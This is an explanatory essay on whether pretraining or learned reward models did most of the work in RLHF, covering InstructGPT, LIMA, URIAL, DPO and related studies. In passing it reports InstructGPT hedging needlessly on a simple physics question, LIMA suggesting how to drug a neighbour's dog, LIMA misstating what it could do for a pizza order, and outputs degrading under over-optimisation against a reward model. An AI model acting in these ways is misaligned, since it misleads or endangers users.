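# Whether pretraining or reward modeling did most of the work in RLHF

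## How RLHF works and what "most of the work" could mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments about which of its outputs are better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. This suits a game with a score, but it is much harder to write a scoring rule for "a helpful answer". RLHF instead trains a second network to imitate human choices and uses that network's scores as the reward.

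In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave RLHF its modern form and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to train behavior that people can recognize but not necessarily demonstrate. In 2022 OpenAI was using RLHF on GPT-3, its large language model, and it named RLHF as the training method for ChatGPT when it released the chatbot that November. Other developers of chat assistants then adopted RLHF.

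People disagree about how much of this success came from RLHF. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026) points out that in standard reinforcement learning, the network starts from random settings and has to learn everything from the reward. A language model starts RLHF after training on an enormous body of text, so it already has grammar, facts and some programming skill. The human judgments may have only refined these abilities, or they may have turned an interesting model into a useful product. The two sides often mean different things by "most of the work", and the differences are easier to see once the procedure is explained.

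### From base model to assistant

The version of RLHF that became standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT.

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. A base model can contain the answer to a question without giving it in a convenient form. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida, and then drifted into dated news items and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built with RLHF and other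 methods, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining to get from the first kind of response to the second.

In InstructGPT the next step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to predict these answers token by token, much as in pretraining. The dataset covered about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors. The researchers trained on the dataset for 16 passes. By the usual measure, error on held-out demonstrations, the model was overfitting after one pass, but further passes kept improving people's ratings of its answers.

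Demonstrations show a model what an acceptable answer looks like, but they don't include worse answers or indicate how much worse those would be. The researchers therefore also collected comparisons, which are human judgments of which outputs are better. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts. The judgments were noisy, with contractors agreeing with one another about 73 percent of the time.

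### The reward model

The comparisons are the training data for a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from an SFT model by removing the final layer, which produces tokens, so that the network produced a score instead. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had earlier started their reward model from a language model because it "needs to understand language". The reward model, which carries the human preferences in RLHF, is therefore itself mostly a product of pretraining.

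Training adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the person preferred (w for "winner"), y_l is the answer that lost, and r is the reward model's score for an answer to that prompt. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The logarithm is natural.

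Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.5 and the other 1.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time. With a gap of 0 it would predict an even split, and with a gap of 3 it would predict 95 percent. The loss on the pair with a gap of 1 is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores closer together and eventually reversed their order.

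The formula rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which assigns every item a positive strength. The chance that one item beats another is its strength divided by their combined strength. If each strength is written as e raised to a score, that chance becomes the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate who will win. In both systems only differences matter, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Developers therefore have to choose the zero point, and for InstructGPT they set it so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

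To test how well reward models learn preferences, Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained the models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the fifth group 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for contractors whose judgments were used in training. This small drop is some evidence that the scores reflect more than the quirks of particular raters.

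### Using the scores

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the complete answer, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT's run used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors. To keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model learned to score, developers also subtract a KL penalty from the reward. This penalty grows as the policy's answers become less typical of the frozen SFT model (the reference model).

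Training with PPO alone made the models worse at several standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage. "InstructGPT" in their paper normally means this mixed version, so even its RLHF stage included some pretraining.

A reward model is also useful without any reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, developers sample n answers from a model, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. The underlying model doesn't change, but if n is 16, every reply requires generating and scoring 16 answers. Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the model already produces. If one answer in twenty is good, a batch of 16 will contain at least one good answer 56 percent of the time, and even a perfect reward model can't find a good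 answer more often than that. Any gain over a single sample comes from selection alone, which helps separate the reward model's contribution from the underlying model's. A related method, rejection sampling, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers, so the extra computation happens during training instead of at each use.

### Four meanings of "most of the work"

Some people may use "work" to mean supplying a model's abilities. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a short Python function and asked about the purpose of a list in it. In the sample they print, GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, as though the question came from an exam. InstructGPT explained the list in a paragraph, not quite correctly. But GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time, so it had at least some ability to read the code before any contractor wrote or ranked anything. Under this meaning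 of "work", the question is whether a post-trained model can do anything that its base model cannot do with the right prompt or enough attempts.

People's preferences between outputs also depend on tone, format and caution. InstructGPT, for example, often hedged. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. In this case, the comparisons changed the model's manner and, if anything, made its answer worse.

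Some improvements are hard to classify as changes in ability or in manner. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits post-training with better results on measures of factuality, but a model can become more factual either by gaining facts or by making fewer things up. InstructGPT's results suggest the latter. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3, and that improvement required no new facts about the world.

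Work can also mean how much computation a stage used or how much information it supplied. A single comparison between two answers carries at most one bit of information, while pretraining draws on a large part of the public internet. These quantities are the easiest to count, but they describe particular models at particular dates. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, used about 5 percent as much computation as pretraining, and he expects the share to keep growing in newer models. Much of that newer training rewards answers that a program can check, so a larger share for reinforcement learning does not necessarily mean a larger share for reward models trained on human feedback.

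Finally, "most of the work" could mean how much developers would have lost by skipping a stage, which depends on what they would have done instead. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, wrote that imitation learning "works nearly as well" as RLHF for commercial purposes at the time, although he was the first author of the 2017 paper and had every reason to think highly of the method. A commenter objected that RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano replied that GPT-3's successors had improved in other ways too, and that ChatGPT owed more to its training as a conversational assistant, its easy access and a public that had not kept up with progress.

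Christiano also pointed to two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on outputs that human reviewers rated highly, and had trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. He judged the difference between them real but modest. The comparison is suggestive but loose, since other commenters noted that the models might also differ in their data. Text-davinci-002 had learned from human ratings too, so the comparison helps isolate the effect of the reward model and PPO but doesn't show how much human judgments contributed in general. Christiano's critic offered Sydney, Microsoft's erratic early Bing chatbot, as an example of a product without RLHF, but was guessing about how Microsoft had trained it.

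The losses from removing each stage do not add up to 100 percent. Without pretraining there would be no fluent answers for anyone to compare, so by this test pretraining is responsible for everything, even though the later stages may still have contributed.

The measures can differ widely, as they do for InstructGPT. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day). Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning run took 60, together less than 2 percent of the pretraining figure. Yet 85 percent of the time, contractors preferred the resulting model's outputs to GPT-3's. They even preferred outputs from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to outputs from the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

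The 85 percent figure reflects the combined effect of demonstrations and reward modeling. It falls to 71 percent when GPT-3 gets a well-chosen prompt with examples of instructions and answers, so prompting alone closes part of the gap. The reward model also influenced this baseline, because the researchers used its scores to choose the prompt. They chose the final SFT model the same way.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's announcement of InstructGPT, suggests thinking of the procedure as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. It reasons from the fact that post-training used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining. That is a fair presumption, but a small amount of well-aimed training could still teach something new, and only testing the abilities themselves would show whether it had.

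People hold three positions on these questions. The first credits pretraining, arguing that the base model already has nearly all the knowledge and skill, and that later training mainly settles how the model presents them. Supporters have developed a sharper version of this view, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. The second credits reward modeling, arguing that learning from comparisons brought large improvements that more text or more demonstrations would not have brought at a similar cost. Others doubt that the credit can be divided, because the reward model is itself a pretrained network and reinforcement learning needs a policy that already produces good answers some of the time.

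## The case that pretraining did most of the work

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) stated the case for pretraining as a testable claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, and alignment, which here includes both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

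A base model might continue a question in many ways, including with the reply a helpful assistant would give. Zhou and colleagues hypothesized that post-training makes the model produce that kind of reply nearly every time. Choosing a format should take much less learning than acquiring facts or skills, so they predicted that a fairly small set of examples would be enough.

The superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal version and attributes much of the later dispute to these undefined terms. Some supporters cite how little data post-training needs, others how few parameters it has to change, and others how much a prompt can do without any training.

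### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in total. They used no reward model and no reinforcement learning. They took 400 of the examples from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 responses themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

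They then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. Crowd workers saw two responses to each prompt and chose the better one or marked them as about equal. LIMA's response won or tied in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard, and 65 percent with DaVinci003 (text-davinci-003), which OpenAI had trained with PPO against a reward model.

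An experiment with conversations supports the hypothesis more directly. Each of LIMA's training examples was a single prompt and response, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten longer test conversations. The researchers then added 30 sample dialogues to the training set and retrained from the base model, and the new version failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty dialogues are very few for learning how conversations work, so Zhou and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model had mostly learned this in pretraining.

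Adding more examples of the same kind seemed to do little. Training a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers did not raise ChatGPT's ratings of its responses. However, critics have since found that performance on many other tasks keeps rising with more post-training.

The headline percentages count ties in LIMA's favor. Crowd workers strictly preferred GPT-4's response 57 percent of the time and Claude's 54 percent. LIMA was also less dependable than a commercial product. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When one user wanted to drug a neighbor's barking dog without anyone noticing, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and described the available tablet sizes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak response.

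A more serious problem for assigning credit is that the competing products had different base models. LLaMA may simply have been a better base model than the one underneath DaVinci003, in which case LIMA could have won even if RLHF had helped DaVinci003 a great deal. GPT-4's lead over LIMA could likewise come from better pretraining, better post-training or both. Isolating the reward model's effect would have required training the same LLaMA with and without one. In the one comparison on the same base model, LIMA usually beat a LLaMA fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. But neither was trained with a reward model, so this result is about the quality of demonstrations.

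Human preferences also entered LIMA through the choice of examples. From Stack Exchange, the researchers took highly rated questions and the top answer to each, if users had voted it to a score of at least 10. They picked the Reddit stories by hand from the most upvoted posts. These votes are much like the data that developers use to train reward models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had trained reward models first on Stack Exchange and Reddit data, then on comparisons made for the purpose.

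In a test with the smaller LLaMA, filtering the Stack Exchange training answers for quality and style raised the model's score by half a point on a six-point scale. People chose the final version of LIMA by inspecting its responses to 50 practice prompts, because error on held-out text was a poor guide to quality, as it had been for InstructGPT.

LIMA therefore shows that a model can become a good assistant without a reward model, but not that it can do so without human judgments of quality. The voters rated text that other people had written, and nobody trained a network to predict their votes or used such predictions to correct LIMA's own responses.

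### Getting an assistant from a prompt

Prompting is in some ways a cleaner test of the hypothesis than LIMA. Fine-tuning on even 1,000 examples changes a network's parameters, but prompting does not, so a prompted base model can draw only on what it learned in pretraining and what the prompt contains.

Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried this in 2021 with base models of up to 52 billion parameters. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and the team placed all 4,600 words before each new request. The prompt made the models better at picking the better of two responses in about 200 test cases covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It also reduced toxic language, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. Larger models produced more toxic text than smaller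 ones without the prompt, but toxicity appeared to fall with model size when the prompt was included.

The prompt lowered small models' scores on programming tests but raised the scores of the two largest models. This fits the hypothesis, since a model with more extensive pretraining should need less help to identify the kind of text it is supposed to continue.

Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits. They worried that a prompt might only teach a model to imitate some blend of its training data, so that it would sound honest without being honest about itself, for example by implying that it could book a flight. LIMA, which also learned by imitation, later did something similar when a user asked it to order a pizza. It gave a placeholder for a link and wrote that it couldn't place the order because it didn't have the user's credit card information, though it couldn't have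 ordered a pizza even with the card.

Anthropic's next papers also suggest that its prompt left much to improve. The company had built the prompt's effect into a model's parameters through context distillation, which trains the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as with it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used the distilled model as a baseline. The paper's reward models were far better than this baseline at identifying the better response in Anthropic's test cases, which is not very surprising, because reward models are trained to do that. Anthropic's later decision to stop using context distillation before RLHF is more telling. *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains that the improvement from reinforcement learning "was much more significant".

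The Anthropic prompt was a rough first attempt. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, got much better results from a shorter one they named URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with carefully styled answers. The answers restate the question in a friendly way, give numbered points and end with a summary. One question asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers sympathy and constructive suggestions along with ethical objections.

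Lin and colleagues used 1,000 instructions and had OpenAI's models grade the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the URIAL prompt, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. Meta's base model Llama-2-70b averaged 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for Meta's chat version. It averaged 3.33 with only a simple template around the instruction. URIAL worked less well with the smaller and weaker Llama-2-7b, which averaged 4.33, compared with 4.47 for the chat version.

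These comparisons hold the base model fixed, unlike most of LIMA's, and Meta had trained its chat versions with RLHF. On this test, at least, prompting the Llama-2-70b base model with about 700 words therefore worked as well as training it with demonstrations, reward modeling and reinforcement learning. Post-training could also make answers worse. The fine-tuned Mistral gave the wrong answer about whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the prompted base model gave the right one.

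As with LIMA, though, the method relied indirectly on human preferences. Lin and colleagues modeled their answers on the style of ChatGPT and similar assistants, which they presumed favored lists because people's feedback had trained their reward models to reward lists. The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred words can convey an assistant's style once somebody knows which style people like. It provides less evidence about how developers could have discovered that style without comparisons. Lin and colleagues also cautioned that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still require training.

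### Tests of URIAL on other models

The results looked less favorable when other researchers tried more models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models, prompted with URIAL, with the versions their developers had tuned. The comparison used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The table shows five of the nine pairs.

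| Model | Prompted base, first turn | Tuned, first turn | Prompted base, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The tuned version scored higher in all nine pairs when averaged over both turns. On the first turn, the prompted base model scored higher only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which were in the original URIAL study.

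The low second-turn scores are partly due to the prompt, which contains no example of a follow-up question. When Zhao and colleagues added two-turn examples, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, more than half of the way to the tuned version's 7.73. They also searched for three extra examples that would raise first-turn scores, and with these the same base model scored 7.81, compared with 8.27 after tuning. Because they chose the examples by their effect on MT-Bench, this figure probably overstates the prompt's benefit somewhat.

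Another of their findings supports the case for pretraining. URIAL's success depended partly on text-generation settings, particularly always taking the most probable token and discouraging repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the tuned version, so it could already follow many instructions. Under other settings the base model's answers deteriorated badly, while the tuned model's stayed good. Some of the benefit of tuning is therefore reliability, which users notice even if the model has learned no new facts or skills.

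The results also changed between generations of models. On the first turn, prompting scored 0.24 points higher than Meta's tuning for Llama-2-70B but 1.25 points lower for Llama-3-70B. Meta may have improved its post-training, or a prompt developed with 2023 models may have suited later ones less well. In either case, the near-equality that Lin and colleagues reported didn't hold for all base models. The gap doesn't measure the contribution of reward models, because the developers' tuning combined demonstrations with preference training and other methods.

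Newer prompting studies have mostly confirmed the cases where prompting had already worked well. *RIDE* (2025) describes a more systematic way to restyle the examples in the prompt, and with this method the base Mistral-7B-v0.1 beat its tuned version on three datasets. But this is one of the two model pairs where URIAL had already done well, and according to Lin and colleagues the tuned version had been through only supervised fine-tuning.

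*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compares the content of responses rather than their scores. It found that a single long answer from a post-trained model often combined the useful points that a base model had spread over several answers. Post-trained models' less varied answers may therefore not mean that training removed something. With a suitable prompt, base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral also produced responses "strikingly similar" to those of their tuned counterparts. These results fit an almost literal reading of the hypothesis that post-training selects and packages material the base model could already produce.

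### How many tokens post-training changes

Lin and colleagues also tested the hypothesis by looking at individual tokens. They had a tuned model answer a question, always taking the most probable token. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen next.

Lin and colleagues found that, across 1,000 questions, the base model's first choice matched the tuned model's token at 77.7 percent of positions, and its top three choices included that token at 92.2 percent. They called the remaining 7.8 percent of positions "shifted". The shifted share was similarly small in three pairs of base and tuned models. One of the tuned models was trained with RLHF and the other two with supervised fine-tuning alone.

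The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and the beginnings of apologies. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the two models agreed on the tokens for the dog's name, weight and length. The differences were greatest near the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that uses this pattern. A base model with 70 billion parameters wrote the answers, but whenever it gave its most likely next word a low probability, a tuned model with 8 billion parameters supplied one word instead. Most of these words came early in the answer. After a few stylistic words, the large model settled into the narrow range of continuations typical of a tuned model. The small model is unlikely to have supplied much knowledge that the large one lacked, so it mainly steered the large model.

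These percentages can overstate how closely the base model's own answers would match the tuned model's. If about 8 percent of tokens are shifted, a 200-token answer contains about 16 points at which the base model would probably have written something else, and after the first it might have produced a quite different answer. Lin and colleagues' method does not capture this divergence, because at every position it gives the base model the text that the tuned model has written so far. A base model that can continue "Thank you for asking! The" with a correct answer has the knowledge, but it may not have started that way on its own.

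*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with the same model after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. With one training recipe, the next-token probabilities barely changed at more than 98 percent of positions. The researchers then had the base model solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models differed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4 percent of the tokens, or about 38 per response, raised accuracy from 8 percent to 25 percent, matching the trained model. Replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices removed the whole gain.

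The reward in this experiment came from correct answers, not from a model of human preferences, so the numbers may not carry over to RLHF. They still show that training can change a model substantially while changing few tokens. The experiment also supports part of the hypothesis. Even where the two models differed strongly, the trained model's first choice of token was among the base model's top three more than 90 percent of the time. Pretraining supplied nearly all of the options, and reinforcement learning made the model much better at choosing among them.

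### GPT-4's exam scores

The evidence so far concerns whole responses, in which knowledge and presentation are hard to tell apart. OpenAI came closer to testing knowledge alone by giving GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of professional and academic exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF model 74.0 percent. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the base model's capability.

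Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. AP Microeconomics, a test for American high school students, fell from 90.0 to 76.7 percent, while AP Chemistry rose from 58.3 to 71.7 percent. But many of these exams are short. The microeconomics exam has 30 questions, so the fall amounts to four answers, and a rise of 12 points on a 25-question mathematics competition amounts to three. The gains and losses were similar in size, so much of the change could be chance, although real changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average.

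The test format favored the base model. Before each question, OpenAI showed the model several solved problems with explanations. These examples showed what form the answer should take, which a model usually learns through RLHF. OpenAI did not compare the models on the written questions, because its method there probably favored a model that follows instructions. The exam result is good evidence that RLHF added little of the knowledge and reasoning that multiple-choice exams measure, but it doesn't show how well the two models could have used that knowledge in an essay or a long piece of work.

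Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern at Anthropic. On standard language tests, their larger RLHF models beat the base models when the prompt contained no solved examples, but the two performed about equally well when examples were included. A few examples could apparently provide most of the benefit of RLHF on these tests. The smallest models got worse at many of the tests after RLHF, which also suggests that the outcome depended on the quality of pretraining.

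GPT-4's base and released versions had nearly equal exam scores but differed much more in conversation. Zhao and colleagues had access to the base version, which averaged 6.50 on MT-Bench with the URIAL prompt, compared with 8.99 for the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023. Any user would notice that difference. Better prompts would have narrowed it, as they did for Llama-3.1-8B. But chatbot users don't normally write three model answers before asking a question, so post-training makes a real contribution by removing the need for them, though the contribution is convenience rather than knowledge.

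### The small share of compute

The last argument for pretraining is that it used far more computation than the later stages. By Ouyang and colleagues' figures for the largest InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning used about 0.13 percent as much computation as pretraining, and PPO about 1.6 percent. The figures leave out reward model training, but the reward model was much smaller than the language model. It seems unlikely that so little additional training could have supplied most of the model's knowledge.

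But compute is a misleading measure of effect. In the same passage, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make their models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in model size. A small training run can have a large effect if it teaches something that pretraining mostly doesn't, and predicting internet text does little to train a model to follow instructions.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such effects in a common unit. A technique has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5 if it improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five would. From published results, they estimated that InstructGPT's fine-tuning had a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following. They put the compute used for fine-tuning at about 0.31 percent of the training compute, which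 is lower than Ouyang and colleagues' figures imply, but both sets of figures show that fine-tuning took relatively little compute.

The estimate is rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single number. A very large gain may also reflect pretraining more than fine-tuning, since training on more web text is an inefficient way to teach a model to follow instructions. On many standard language tests they found no gain from InstructGPT's fine-tuning, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict if those tests measure knowledge and capabilities. Even the gain of 3,900 doesn't isolate the reward model's contribution, because they assessed the whole recipe, including the demonstrations.

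## The case that learned reward models added substantially

People can often recognize a good answer that they could not have written. Someone who has never written a story can still say which of two is better. A model trained only on demonstrations learns from answers that contractors wrote. A reward model learns from their judgments of which answers are better, so it could guide a language model toward better answers than the contractors would have written themselves.

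The main early evidence comes from OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts and on InstructGPT. In both projects, people judged models trained with and without a reward model.

### What imitation leaves out

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that supervised fine-tuning does not distinguish serious mistakes from trivial ones. At each position in a human-written demonstration, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token the person wrote. For example, if a demonstration reads "My brother crashed my car" and the model splits its probability evenly between "brother" and "father", the loss for that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss is the same if the model splits its probability evenly between "crashed" and "wrecked". Training therefore counts the two errors equally, although a person comparing two summaries would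 object to "father", which gets the story wrong, and ignore "wrecked", which hardly matters.

Stiennon and colleagues saw two further problems with imitation. It pushes a model toward every demonstration, including careless ones. It also trains the model only to continue text that a person wrote, but in use the model continues its own text, so one mistake can lead to others. Reinforcement learning trains the model on complete answers that it generated itself.

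Comparisons also include examples of what to avoid. For a harmful request, developers can pair a harmful answer with a refusal and train the reward model to score the refusal much higher. Lambert argued in *How RLHF actually works* (Interconnects, 2023) that this kind of contrast is very hard to convey through supervised learning.

Finally, a reward model lets a policy train on many more outputs than people have judged. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons, which took thousands of hours of labeling. In each main reinforcement learning run, the policy generated a million summaries and the reward model scored each one, or about 15 for every human comparison. Developers can also reuse a reward model in later runs. However, the scores are imperfect, and training too hard against them eventually makes the summaries worse.

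### Why checking may be easier to learn than generating

These arguments leave a puzzle. A reward model cannot extract more information about people's preferences from a set of comparisons than the comparisons contain, so developers could skip it and train the language model on the comparisons directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, does this. It keeps the reward model's loss function but replaces the score r(x, y) with

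β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the policy's probability of answer y given prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability of the same answer, and β is a constant. Training raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, relative to the reference model.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training with or without a separate reward model leads to the same policy under ideal conditions, including perfect optimization and a reward model that can represent exactly the same preferences as the policy. They wanted to know why using a separate reward model has usually worked better in practice.

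One experiment used the Reddit summarization task and Pythia language models. The researchers trained a policy with DPO on human comparisons. They also trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. A policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers used the best and worst as a new pair for DPO. This second procedure used no additional human judgments, yet GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred its summaries. Their win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the difference stayed about the same when the researchers used only a fraction of the comparisons.

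Both procedures used the same optimization method and settings, so these can't explain the difference. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second procedure barely helped, which suggests the benefit did not come simply from having more samples.

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that checking an output is simpler than generating it. A network that judges a summary must detect whether the main points are present and correct, while one that writes a summary must choose a suitable token at every position. If networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, a set of comparisons may be enough to train a good reward model but not enough to train a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning can then search only among policies that do well according to a fairly simple reward model. In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries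 nearly as well as one the same size as the policy.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than generating. The researchers tested this in two ways:

- They asked for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. The reward model then improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- They replaced the preference judgments with ROUGE-L, an automatic score for how closely a summary's wording follows a reference summary. A network can predict this score perfectly only if it knows the reference summary, and in that case it could simply copy it. Here the reward model brought no improvement.

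Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement by any method. But the ROUGE-L scores could still have risen, since a second round of ordinary DPO raised them slightly. The explanation also implies that the advantage would vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then fully determine the policy.

This is good evidence, but it comes from one task and one family of models, and Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may contribute. Both methods in their experiment use human comparisons, so it shows the value of a separate reward model but not how much comparisons add to demonstrations.

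A mathematical result by Setlur and colleagues, summarized in *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), bears more directly on demonstrations. It concerns experts who solve the same problem in different ways. The shortfall from imitating them shrinks no faster than 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, while the shortfall with a learned checker shrinks as 1/n. Quadrupling the data would at best halve the shortfall from imitation, but would cut the shortfall with a checker by three quarters. Contractors who write demonstrations also differ in approach, although real language models may not satisfy the result's assumptions.

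Other theoretical work shows that a separate reward model can also be a disadvantage. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) relates the error of RLHF to the complexity of the reward and the error of DPO to the complexity of the policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy cannot represent the ideal behavior. When only the reward model is limited in this way, DPO does at least as well as RLHF.

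Shi and colleagues also constructed a case where both networks are adequate but data is scarce. Suppose an answer has d features and people care about only k of them. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, while a reward model designed to find a few important features can reduce the error to roughly k log(d)/n. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, d is 1,000 and k log(d) is about 69. The formulas leave out constants and some smaller factors, so the advantage could be larger or smaller than this.

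In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between models' ability to judge fiction and their ability to write it. They had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters write several stories for a prompt, compare them in pairs, and pick the best. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts by the same Qwen3 model. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was greater for the larger model. The researchers then trained the smaller model on judgments made by a frozen copy of itself, adding new criteria as training went on. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to those of the original model 70.5 percent of the time.

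So a model can recognize better stories than it usually writes, and training can use this ability. But the judge was an existing language model that had not been trained on new human comparisons, so the result supports the general argument about recognition more than the case for reward models trained on human preferences.

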